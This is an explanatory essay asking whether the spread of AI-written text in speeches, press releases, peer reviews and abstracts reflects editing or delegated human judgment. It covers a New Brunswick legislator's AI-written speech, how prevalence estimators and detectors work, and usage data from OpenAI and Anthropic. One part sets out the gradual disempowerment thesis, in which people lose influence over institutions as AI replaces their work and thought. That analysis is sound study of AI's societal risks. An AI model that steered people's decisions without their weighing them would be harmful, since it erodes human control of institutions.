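# Does the spread of AI-written text show delegated judgment or only editing?

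## The two readings and what each claims

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, rewrite, translate and answer questions. They have become ordinary writing tools since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers can now measure traces of them in press releases, peer reviews and parliamentary motions. These researchers usually publish a prevalence estimate, which is an estimate of how much of a body of text is LLM-modified. Text is LLM-modified if an LLM wrote it or changed it substantially, beyond correcting spelling and basic grammar.

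People disagree about what the share of AI-written text means. On the editing reading, the people who sign these texts already knew what they wanted to say and used a model to say it faster, more smoothly or in another language. On the delegation reading, they let models supply the content, the argument and sometimes the decision. Some AI safety researchers regard this delegation as an early sign of gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces human work and thought in its institutions. A single text can fit both readings, as a speech in eastern Canada did in the summer of 2026.

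### One speech, two histories

On June 9, 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick, spoke for just under 34 minutes, according to the recording times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026). In part of the speech, he argued against creating advocacy offices, saying that citizens often come to expect more of them than their powers allow. According to Beschizza (2026), in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, his next words offered "a more natural, flowing version of that section", one that would sound like a legislative speech "rather than a series of short points". A chatbot had evidently written that line to its user, and Oliver read it to the chamber.

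Oliver carried on, and six minutes later he read out a similar line, which promised a "more developed" version of the same section. *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the humorous legal blog Lowering the Bar, describes a third such line. Oliver began a sentence about what the section "adds roughly", then stopped and excused himself.

Suppose Oliver or an aide typed his objections to advocacy offices as brief notes, including the remark about citizens' expectations. The notes sounded choppy when spoken, so he pasted them into a chatbot and asked for something smoother. The model joined the sentences, but the objections and the opposition to the offices remained his own.

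Suppose instead that someone asked the chatbot for a long speech against the proposal and got back a list of points. The list was dry, so the person asked for a version that sounded like a speech, then for a longer one, and printed the result. In this case, nobody on Oliver's side thought of the objection about expectations or asked whether it was true.

The leaked lines fit either reading. "A series of short points" could equally describe a politician's notes or a chatbot's first answer. The offer of a "more developed" version slightly favors delegated judgment, since a speaker who only wanted smoother prose would not need more material. But legislators padded their speeches long before chatbots existed, and a member can ask for more words around points he firmly holds.

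Oliver's slowness to notice the stray lines is good evidence that he had not checked the printout. Where the content came from is a separate question, since a man can write every point himself, have a model smooth them and never proofread, or take a whole speech from a model and go through it line by line. The recording is mostly evidence about whether anyone weighed the content, while the chat log would show where it came from.

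People who commented on the speech chose an account of how it was written anyway. According to Lowering the Bar, Oliver said he had "employed AI to help prepare speaking notes". Megan Mitton, a Green member, objected that voters had not elected legislators to "have generative AI write 40-minute speeches for us" and that members should "use our own brains and thoughts". CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) includes both versions, with "AI-written" in the headline and a narrower report in the text that Oliver had confirmed using AI to prepare the speech.

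Research findings change in the same way when they reach the public. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) ran a text classifier over written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one. When the classifier flags a full text, they write, a model wrote a significant part of it or "at the very least, significantly edited" it. A flag therefore doesn't show whether the model wrote the text or edited it. In September 2026, Euronews ran a story, apparently about this work, titled *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters*. Suvanto and colleagues had deliberately excluded transcribed speeches from their data, and the motions they studied are members' proposals, not laws.

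### What an author can hand over

"Using AI to write" covers too many different acts to argue about usefully. It helps to ask what has passed to the model from the named author, meaning the person or body under whose name a text appears and who answers for it. The table gives six answers, from least to most consequential, using an imaginary speech on the same subject as Oliver's.

| What the author hands over | What the model does | What the author still settles |
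|---|---|---|
| Wording | Turns the note "people will expect too much" into a finished sentence | Every claim in the speech, and the order of the claims |
| Organization | Moves the objection about cost ahead of the one about expectations | Which objections to raise, and with what support |
| Supporting content | Adds examples, figures or comparisons with other provinces | The objections themselves |
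| Argument | Comes up with the objections | Whether to oppose the office |
| Stance | Recommends opposing it | Whether to follow the recommendation |
| Decision | In effect, determines the vote | Only the formality of casting it |

Polishing means asking a model to improve the wording of a text the author has already written. It belongs in the top row and sometimes in the second. Translation also belongs in the top row, although it replaces every word of the original. A measure of how many words the model changed would therefore rank a faithful translation as the heaviest intervention, even though the author may have handed over only the language.

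When someone asks a model to draft text, how much judgment they delegate depends on what they supply. Someone who supplies a two-page outline leaves the wording to the model, and perhaps some of the organization. Someone who writes only "Write a speech against the advocacy office" leaves the argument to the model too, but still chooses the stance. If the prompt says "about" instead of "against," the model chooses the stance as well. The finished speeches might look much alike in all three cases.

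An author delegates judgment by accepting a model's claims, arguments or decisions without weighing them independently. The last condition is essential, because a person can delegate the drafting and still judge the result. For example, a legislator might ask a chatbot for the best case against the office and get four objections. She strikes out two as weak, checks the third against the bill, changes her mind about an amendment because of the fourth, and delivers a speech written mostly by the model. A detector would probably flag the speech even though she judged the arguments herself.

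In the reverse case, her colleague asks the chatbot how he should vote, accepts the answer without further thought and writes the speech himself. He has delegated his judgment completely, but no analysis of the text will detect it. So the amount of AI-written text could overstate or understate how much judgment people delegate, and the error may differ between institutions.

Some cases may fall between the two readings. An author may intend to hand over only the wording, but the AI's edits may also make a claim firmer or shift an argument. Experiments could measure how often this happens. If it is common, "I only used it for editing" can be sincere and still be poor evidence of who determined the content.

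### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The delegation reading is more than a complaint about lazy authors because it connects to a larger argument, made in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states, for all their failures, broadly produce what people want. It attributes this partly to deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly to the more easily overlooked fact that these systems need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. The officials who carry out its orders can also use discretion or refuse.

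If AI takes over enough of this labor and thought, institutions will need people less and will be under much less pressure to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. They also expect deliberate control to weaken. Elections would continue, but a politician who "ostensibly" makes the decisions might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Trouble in one system would spread to the others, because economic power brings political influence and politics reshapes the economy. In the extreme case, people would no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

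Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives are enough to cause this, even without an AI system that seeks power. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses ground to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. This is a forecast, and it could fail at several points, for instance if people keep control of the systems that do the work. But it explains why anyone would see significance in a dull speech about advocacy offices. Writing such a speech used to require someone, whether the member, an aide or a party researcher, to think about the question for an afternoon. Someone still does that thinking if the model only tidies the prose, but if the model supplies the case, the legislature depends slightly less on human thinking without anyone having decided that it should.

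Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures for tracking the process, including the proportion of widely consumed content created primarily by humans as opposed to AI. Prevalence estimates look like a first attempt at that measure, but whether a text was "created primarily by" a human depends on which row of the table counts as creation. The paper lists as an open research question how to distinguish beneficial augmentation of human abilities from displacement of human influence.

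### Who holds which view

Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper, included British MPs' use of ChatGPT for their House of Commons speeches in a public roundup of warning signs in the autumn of 2025. He treated it as one of the more mundane entries, beside Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister. The economists who studied ChatGPT's logs, by contrast, stress editing, because most requests for help with writing concern text that the user has supplied. Douglas discussed their study in the same roundup. He was glad to have the data but advised some suspicion of what AI companies report about their own products, because they have an incentive to define the categories in their own favor.

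British politicians are divided along similar lines. According to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat told the Commons that the other side was offering "ChatGPT generated press releases", and cited the phrase "I rise to speak" as the giveaway. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that his team plays bingo with such phrases, and that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT daily to draft letters and speeches. He defends the practice as necessary for someone who receives more than 500 emails a week. In another PoliticsHome article, an MP whom a fellow passenger had photographed using ChatGPT on a train described it as getting help to "refine my response to a constituent".

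Tugendhat's test illustrates a common mistake in these arguments. A stock phrase is evidence about wording, the top row of the table. The charge that members are reciting someone else's thoughts also assumes that anyone who delegates the wording delegates the rest.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is an awkward case for that assumption. In a note before the references, its authors thank two Claude models and ChatGPT for help with "various parts of writing and editing". Depending on how much the models changed, some of the paper may well count as LLM-modified text. It would be odd to conclude that the models settled its thesis, which builds on years of earlier human work that the paper cites. Still, "writing and editing" is about as vague as Oliver's "speaking notes", and outsiders who accept one description but scoff at the other are relying on what they know about the authors. They are probably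 right to, because authors' ability to explain and defend what they signed is better evidence of who made the judgments in it than the style of the prose.

### What each reading predicts

Both readings are consistent with the same texts, so comparing them requires evidence from outside the text. The most direct evidence is a record of the writing process, such as chat logs, keystrokes and saved drafts. If people mainly use AI to edit, the record should show them supplying paragraphs or detailed notes and rejecting or reworking much of the output. If they delegate judgment, it should show short prompts and answers used nearly unchanged. A log can still mislead, because an author may have thought hard before typing a short prompt.

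A second test is to compare a text before and after the model worked on it. Ordinary editing preserves the author's stance and hedges, which are phrases such as "may" or "in this sample" that limit how certain a claim is. If the model regularly changes these and authors leave the changes in, part of the judgment is moving to the model, even when everyone involved would call the work polishing.

Other differences between the two readings appear only across many authors. The editing reading can explain any amount of convergence in vocabulary, because a shared editor makes people sound alike. It less easily explains why different authors would arrive at the same ideas, arguments or conclusions. The delegation reading predicts this content homogenization, at least among people who use similar models in similar ways. It also predicts that a new version of a popular model could shift many people's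 positions at once, which a change of copy editor would not do.

Authors who only had help with the prose should be able to recall their main claims, give reasons for them, and notice when the text contains something they do not believe. People who handed over the argument should do worse, especially on questions the text does not already answer. A live debate would have tested Oliver on this far better than the recording of his speech can.

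The clearest cases are texts that amount to decisions, such as a reviewer's recommendation to reject a paper, a motion, or a vote. On the editing reading, the verdicts would have been the same without the model, a prediction that could easily turn out to be false. If recommendations depend on whether a reviewer used AI, or on which model, then AI is contributing more than wording. And if gradual disempowerment is under way, we would expect this dependence to grow over time, as authors hand over items further down the table and institutions stop setting aside time for people to think decisions through.

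## What a prevalence figure can and cannot show

The best-known prevalence estimates come from a Stanford group around the computer scientists Weixin Liang and James Zou. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, by late 2024, about 18% of text in American consumer complaints was LLM-modified, as was up to 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. The journal *Patterns* published the study in October 2025, and Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* carried the publisher's headline, "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024".

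The headline changed "modified" to "wrote", and a share of sentences to a share of press releases. Liang and colleagues sometimes make the first change themselves, as when they describe the 18% of complaint text as generated by an LLM. Their calculation supports a narrower claim.

### How the mixture estimator works

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the method to study peer reviews. It finds the mix of human and model text that best accounts for the words in a whole corpus, without classifying individual texts.

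The researchers start with text from before ChatGPT, which they can assume people wrote. For each word on a list (only adjectives, in the peer review study), they record the fraction of sentences that contain it. They then have a model produce text of the same kind and record the same fractions. These fractions define two probability distributions, P for human text and Q for model text. To calculate the probability of a sentence under P, they multiply together one factor for each word on the list. The factor is the word's fraction in human text if the sentence contains the word, and one minus that fraction if it does not. They calculate the probability under Q the same way, using the fractions from model text. This method treats words as independent, which they are not, but it reduces the computation needed.

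Next, the researchers treat the corpus they want to study as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the unknown share of model text. Their estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable, which is the value that maximizes the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences x.

Suppose the estimate used only one word, "pivotal", which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 11 of every 1,000 model sentences. If it occurs in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the corpus, the best-fitting share of model sentences is 20%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The real method does this for the whole list of words at once.

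Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing old reviews with AI-generated ones in known proportions, and their estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions. The 2025 study applied the method to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 releases from UN country teams. The table gives its estimates as percentages of sentences. The last column shows the estimate for text that predates ChatGPT, which should be zero.

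| Corpus | 2023 | 2024 | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) | 1.8% |
| Corporate releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) | 2.3% |
| Corporate releases on PR Newswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September) | 2.9% |
| UN press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) | 2.5% |

The estimates run slightly high throughout this range. When the researchers tested a blend of UN releases that was 10% model text, the method estimated 13.1%. The true share for UN releases in 2024 is therefore probably nearer 11% than the estimated 13.7%, provided that the model text in circulation resembles the model text in the test. An error of this size does not change the finding that use rose steeply in 2023. The "up to 24%" figure needs a bigger qualification, since the figure on PR Newswire, the older and better-known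 service, was about a third lower.

### Excess vocabulary and newer figures

Anyone who uses the mixture method has to guess which models and prompts writers use, because Q depends on them. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this guess by adapting a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years. Using 14 million biomedical abstracts, the researchers extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that writers had used a model on at least 4.5% of abstracts. Pooling 222 rarer style words raised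 this minimum to about 11%. The true share could be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

Two members of the same group have since tightened the bound in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, 17 points above the expected 33%. Models could only have added the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67 of abstracts, or 25%, must have gone through a model. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every model-edited paper contains at least one, and the bound comes close to the true share. For open-access biomedical papers, the bound reached 77% for 2025 as a whole and 89% in December.

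A paper counts toward the 89% if a model left traces anywhere in it. When Holzwarth and colleagues instead took random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract, the December figures ranged from 32% for methods sections to 68% for discussion sections.

For complaints, press releases and UN text, the published series still ends in the autumn of 2024. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (August 2026), reprints it without an update. The newer figures measure other things. The percentage in PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) is the share of professionals who reported using AI, and its publisher sells AI-powered distribution. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language webpages it sampled in July 2026, but many of those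 pages are too old for AI to have written them. All of these figures could be accurate, because they are shares of papers, professionals and webpages.

### How the same figure can fit polishing or drafting

A prevalence estimate could in principle count only text a model drafted, or any text a model touched. With the mixture method, which one it counts depends on the model text researchers produce to make Q, since α measures resemblance to that text.

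For the peer review study, the researchers gave a model a paper and asked for a review, so the model supplied both the criticisms and the prose. For the 2025 study, they had a model condense complaints and press releases that people had written before ChatGPT into bullet points, then expand the points into full text. Liang, writing about scientific papers, explains that this procedure is meant to show how a human text would read if a model had conveyed almost the same content.

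A person supplied the content behind every text used to build Q, so the 24% estimate measures resemblance to prose that a model wrote from human material. If a company lists the facts of its announcement and has ChatGPT turn them into paragraphs, the announcement would count in full. The company has handed over the wording and some of the organization, but perhaps nothing else.

Other researchers build Q by rewriting finished text. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, gave real abstracts to GPT-3.5 with the instruction "Revise the following sentences" and estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts were in ChatGPT's style in early 2024. Liang's group had estimated 18% for abstracts from the same repository at about the same time. *Beyond Via* (2026) uses a prompt that is more explicitly about polishing, with instructions to improve clarity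 and tone without altering the technical meaning.

The "pivotal" example shows how the choice of Q can produce such a difference. If a model that only revises text uses the word in 6 of every 1,000 sentences instead of 11, the same corpus yields an α of 40% instead of 20%. Each revised text shifts the average less, so it takes more of them to explain the same total shift. The two studies of computer science abstracts also differed in other ways, such as which words they used, so Q may not account for the whole gap between 18% and 35%. Geng and Trotta prefer to call their result an "impact" rather than a proportion, and note that it could exceed 1 if authors use more precise prompts than those in their study.

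Revision prompts also differ in their effects. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), narrow revision prompts shortened abstracts by over a quarter, while a comprehensive one shortened them by just over a tenth and produced a distinct style. Polishing therefore leaves no standard trace that researchers could subtract from a prevalence figure.

The best evidence on this point comes from tests in which Liang and co-authors kept Q fixed and varied what the model did. In the peer review study, proofreading barely changed the estimate. But when a model expanded the outline of a human review, the method counted the result in full, even though the criticisms came from the human reviewer. Liang and colleagues therefore say they do not believe many reviewers have ChatGPT write entire reviews. Liang's dissertation reports a similar test on scientific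 abstracts. Proofreading added about one percentage point to the estimate. Restructuring, in which the model rewrote paragraphs but preserved the scientific ideas, brought it to around 50%, and full generation brought it as high as 97%.

If a model restructured a share *r* of a corpus and generated a share *g*, then α is roughly 0.5*r* + 0.97*g*, so α alone cannot determine both shares. An α of 24% could mean that the model generated a quarter of the text and restructured none, that it restructured almost half and generated none, or some combination of the two. The weights for press releases would differ from those for scientific abstracts, but the ambiguity would remain. The excess-vocabulary method has the same limitation, since a model can add "delves" to an abstract while writing the first draft or polishing the final one.

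Prevalence figures are more useful for comparing groups, and some of the differences bear on whether writers are delegating judgment or only editing. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries show signs of model use, against 72% from the rest of the world, as one would expect if many authors mainly want help with English. But they also estimate that model use is about twice as common in the discussion, where authors interpret their results, as in the methods, which suggests delegated judgment. Newspapers show a similar pattern. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), opinion pieces in three major papers were 6.4 times as likely as the same papers' news articles to contain AI-generated content.

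Neither kind of comparison is decisive. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse. A discussion section also has more prose to polish than a list of reagents, and outside contributors may face fewer rules about AI than a newspaper's reporters do.

### What a flag implies about one text

Editors, teachers and voters usually want to know about a particular document. Suppose a detector flags it, and assume for simplicity that a model either drafted or polished each text. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model drafted the document rather than polished it are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the detector flags drafted texts divided by the rate at which it flags polished ones.

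If a detector flags AI-drafted and AI-polished text equally often, a flag doesn't help distinguish them. A reader who thought drafting was half as common as polishing would have no reason to change that estimate after seeing a flag. Detectors may flag heavily polished text almost as often as drafted text.

A better detector might flag 95% of drafted texts and 30% of polished ones. Applied to 100 drafted and 200 polished texts, it would flag 95 of the first group and 60 of the second. Of the 155 flagged texts, 61% would be drafted, so a flag raises the odds that a text was drafted from 1:2 to about 1.6:1. Someone who treated every flagged text as drafted would still be wrong almost two times in five. The absence of a flag would be stronger evidence that a text was only polished, since only 5 of the 145 unflagged texts would be drafted.

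The answer also depends on the starting odds of drafting to editing, which the detector cannot measure. One possible source is a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, included in a table by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. If we ignore the overlap between the groups and assume that they answered equally honestly, the starting odds are 1 to 3.5. With the same detector, the probability that AI drafted a flagged paper is then just under half. Detectors that grade the degree of AI involvement are meant to improve the likelihood ratio, but interpreting their results still requires starting odds.

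### From drafting to delegated judgment

Even if we knew that a model had drafted a text, we would not know whether its author had weighed the content. Suppose that for one in ten drafted texts, the author accepted what the model wrote without independent thought. With the original odds, a text flagged by the better detector would then have about a 6% chance of being a model's draft that its author accepted in this way. If the share were nine in ten, the chance would be 55%. Counting delegation among the polished texts would raise both figures. Word frequencies cannot show which share is more likely, so the most important quantity in the calculation has to come from other evidence.

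How much judgment a writer can delegate to a model depends partly on what she knows that the model does not. A customer who types "charged twice in March, called three times, want a refund" may get back a page of firm, well-organized prose. The model had no access to her account or her phone calls, so the grievance has to be hers. She could still delegate some judgment, for instance by leaving in a legal claim that the model added and she never checked. A peer reviewer can delegate far more, because the model can read the submission and propose the verdict as well as the wording. A 15% share of LLM-modified text would therefore be weaker evidence of delegated judgment in consumer complaints than in peer reviews.

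The opposite error is harder to correct because it leaves nothing to measure. The imaginary legislator who lets a chatbot decide his vote but writes his own speech does not raise α, because his words fit P. Neither do ministers who consult chatbots about policy and then speak in their own words.

Liang and colleagues suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound, since they cannot reliably detect model text that people have edited heavily. This is reasonable for estimating how many people use models when they write, but not for estimating delegated judgment, because some of the text they do detect comes from writers who considered every point in it.

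Trends raise the same problem. Estimates for complaints and corporate press releases were nearly flat from late 2023 to late 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have reached saturation, or that newer models' text may have become harder to distinguish from human writing. People might also have begun asking chatbots for text less often and for advice more often. In that case, α could stay level or fall while people delegated more of their judgment.

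## What usage records show about how people write with AI

Chatbot companies store their users' requests, so they have evidence of how people write with AI that published prose can't provide. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations and found that writing accounted for about 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of all writing messages, at work or elsewhere, were requests to change text that the user had supplied, and the rest were requests for new text. This suggests that people use ChatGPT more for editing than for delegating judgment.

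### How the ChatGPT study sorted messages

The researchers, many of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled messages that adults sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. To protect users' privacy, they read none of the messages themselves and had GPT-5 classify them. GPT-5 received each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, then assigned it one of 24 topics and labeled it "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (requesting a piece of work) or "expressing" (neither). The researchers tested their instructions to GPT-5 on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the model's labels with human ones.

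Writing made up 28.1% of all messages, divided as follows.

| Request | Share of all messages | Share of writing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or critique supplied text | 10.6% | 38% |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | 28% |
| Translation | 4.5% | 16% |
| Other writing, including arguments and summaries | 5.0% | 18% |

Requests to edit or translate existing text make up 54% of writing messages, a narrow majority. The share that counts as changing the user's text reaches two-thirds only if most of the last row is included. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the additional category is the generation of arguments and summaries. Summarizing a report that the user pasted in starts from existing text, but a user who asks for an argument may be handing over much more than wording.

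Users may also supply text they didn't write, such as a colleague's memo or another chatbot's answer, and GPT-5 would often be unable to detect this. If Oliver's aide had copied a chatbot's list of points into a new conversation and asked for a smoother version, the request would have looked like editing. The editing category also includes requests for criticism, which may be about whether an argument works rather than whether a sentence reads well.

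Across all topics, 49% of messages asked for information or advice and 40% asked for a piece of work. Among work-related messages, 56% asked for a piece of work and 35% asked for information or advice, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's summary of the paper. The advice messages matter here because the two-thirds figure leaves out a legislator who asks a chatbot how to vote but writes his own speech. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through "decision support", but their categories do not show whether people weigh the advice before they accept it.

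Over the year to mid-2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. The number of writing messages still roughly quadrupled, because work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold. The change in shares resembles the shift from text to advice that could keep prevalence estimates flat while people delegate more, but people weren't asking for less text.

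OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, sorted by broad topic and by the same three intents. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This figure compares two settings, although the title suggests a change over time. "Doing" also includes coding and analysis, and the category doesn't separate editing a text from drafting one. The two-thirds figure describes messages sent before July 2025.

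Neither the original study nor the newer series covers business accounts, and OpenAI acknowledges that its data probably underrepresent business use. Press officers may well use accounts that their employers pay for, so the records are thin for press releases, where Liang and colleagues found some of the highest shares of LLM-modified text. The gap matters less for complaints to regulators, since customers probably write those using personal accounts.

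### From messages to texts

Editing can account for most writing messages but only a minority of texts. Suppose a consultant sends ChatGPT 30 writing messages in a month. She uses 20 to revise the phrasing of two reports she wrote herself and 10 to have ChatGPT draft ten blog posts, one prompt each. Two-thirds of her messages are about editing, but ChatGPT drafted 10 of her 12 texts.

The share of texts that are edited rather than drafted depends on how many messages each kind takes. If two-thirds of messages concern editing, and an edited text takes *k* times as many messages as a drafted one, that share is 2/(2 + *k*). For the consultant, *k* is 10 and the share is one-sixth. If *k* is only 2, half the texts are edited. Message counts can also understate editing. Someone might proofread a letter with one message but send a draft back several times, and if *k* is 0.5, editing accounts for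 80% of texts.

Even a count of texts would not be comparable with a prevalence estimate, which describes text that reached readers. People may use ChatGPT to edit many private emails that researchers will never sample, and to draft a smaller number of long, public web pages. Most of the LLM-modified text in public would then be drafted by ChatGPT, even though most of the texts people used it for were edited.

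### How Anthropic counts delegation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts whole conversations into five patterns in its Economic Index, so a report that takes twenty rounds of editing in one conversation counts once. Two patterns are grouped as "automation". In one, called directive, the user hands over a task, and in the other the user keeps sending the result back for changes. The other three, grouped as "augmentation", are working through a task with Claude, having Claude check one's work, and learning.

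Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first issue of Anthropic's index, in February 2025, classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. By that September, the index recorded a rise in directive conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that augmentation made up 52% of a sample from November 2025. Anthropic (2026) then found a slight increase in augmentation in February 2026, which came from more learning and checking. The series therefore shows no steady increase in handing over whole tasks.

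People who had joined at least six months earlier were also much less likely than newcomers to give directive instructions, and more likely to work through a task with Claude. They may have learned that working through a task together works better. But early adopters may have differed from the start, and the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up.

These percentages cover all uses of Claude, including coding, which made up about a third of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February. They are also a poor measure of delegated judgment, because Anthropic counts some requests as automation even though the user may be handing over only the wording. Its examples are "translate this document" and a request to edit an email, followed by "make it more casual". Someone who asks Claude whether an argument is sound and believes the answer has delegated much more, but her conversation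 could be counted as augmentation.

OpenAI and Anthropic classify the same act in ways that seem to support opposite conclusions. When a user asks a chatbot to make her email more casual, OpenAI counts the request as editing and Anthropic counts it as automation. The figures "two-thirds editing" and "43% automation" therefore measure different things and can't be compared directly.

### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

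In January 2026, Anthropic began having Claude rate how much autonomy the user gave it in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") (Anthropic, 2026). This comes closer to measuring delegated judgment than a count of changed words does. Translations score among the lowest, along with calculations and simple questions, because the source text largely determines the correct translation. Websites and presentations score high because many different results would satisfy the request and Claude has to choose among them. The scale ranks translation as a light intervention, although a count of changed words would rank it as a heavy one.

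In the latest issue of the index, from June 2026, Anthropic compares this score in Claude Code with the score in ordinary chat and its office agent Cowork combined. Claude Code is a tool built for programmers that can carry out long tasks by itself, and some people also use it for prose. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About a third of that difference arose because people used Claude Code for different kinds of output, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks. Claude Code sessions run on stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same model, Sonnet.

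The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt, although the requests were similar.

In thirteen rounds, an author could reject claims, add her own experience and change the argument, or she could give only instructions such as "shorter" and "punchier". A single prompt could be one line or three pages of notes. But an author who sends only one prompt gives the model no feedback on the result, so any judgment she made of it happened outside the session.

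The difference also suggests how much *k* can vary. Suppose people write 20 posts in chat, using 13 messages for each, and 80 posts in Claude Code, using one message for each. Chat then accounts for 76% of the messages (260 of 340) but only 20% of the posts. OpenAI's public data exclude Codex, its counterpart to Claude Code, so they omit the kind of tool with which people are most likely to produce a whole text from one prompt.

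AI can write some text without a prompt from a person. Businesses can connect Claude to their own software, and Anthropic reports that use through these connections is far more likely to be directive than conversations on its site. Automated sales and outreach, which includes drafting emails to strangers, at least doubled its share of this traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. A business using Claude this way presumably decided what to sell and to whom, but an email may go out under a salesperson's name without anyone having considered what it claims.

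Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in Claude Code use generally, people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. This division may be harmless for a program, because the user can run it and see whether it works. But someone who wants an opinion piece might decide only to "argue against the advocacy office", which would leave every argument to Claude.

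One result from chat and Cowork supports the view that people use AI to edit. Claude's answers generally require about one more year of education to read than the prompts that produced them. This gap almost disappears for writing aimed at an audience. It is 0.3 years for emails, zero for academic papers and slightly negative for blog posts. Anthropic suggests that users may be pasting in drafts or source material that already resembles the intended text. If they were mostly typing "write me a post about tax reform", the prompts would probably be simpler than the posts. However, the estimate is indirect, and someone else may have written the source material.

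The more text a prompt produces, the harder it is to evaluate. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Much of that output is presumably working material that nobody needs to read closely, and few workplaces use AI as heavily. But employees who can't read everything have to choose what to check, and they will accept some of the rest on trust.

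### The companies as judges of their own products

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the product they are measuring, which is why Raymond Douglas advised suspicion of how they define their categories. The ChatGPT study, for example, put generating arguments in the same category as writing summaries and counted both as changes to the user's text. This raised the share of such changes from just over half to two-thirds, which makes ChatGPT look more like an editor. The increase doesn't show that the researchers chose the category for that reason, since summaries do start from existing text.

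The companies have an interest in reassuring people who fear that AI will do their thinking for them, but also in persuading businesses that it can do their work. OpenAI's "From asking to doing" serves the second purpose. Anthropic counts email edits as automation, which makes Claude look more like a replacement for its users than a stricter definition of automation would.

Independent access would help, and Anthropic tried a limited form of it in spring 2026. It let three outside groups use its data to answer their own questions, and it had no right to block inconvenient findings. One group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, studied how people collaborate with Claude. According to Anthropic's summary of the results (2026), people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. But in over half of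 conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

The two results are compatible. If both percentages describe the same set of conversations, then in at least about a quarter of them, people handed over a consequential task while still directing the work. For example, someone who tells Claude to draft a firm reply to her landlord is directing the work, even if she doesn't check the draft's legal claim.

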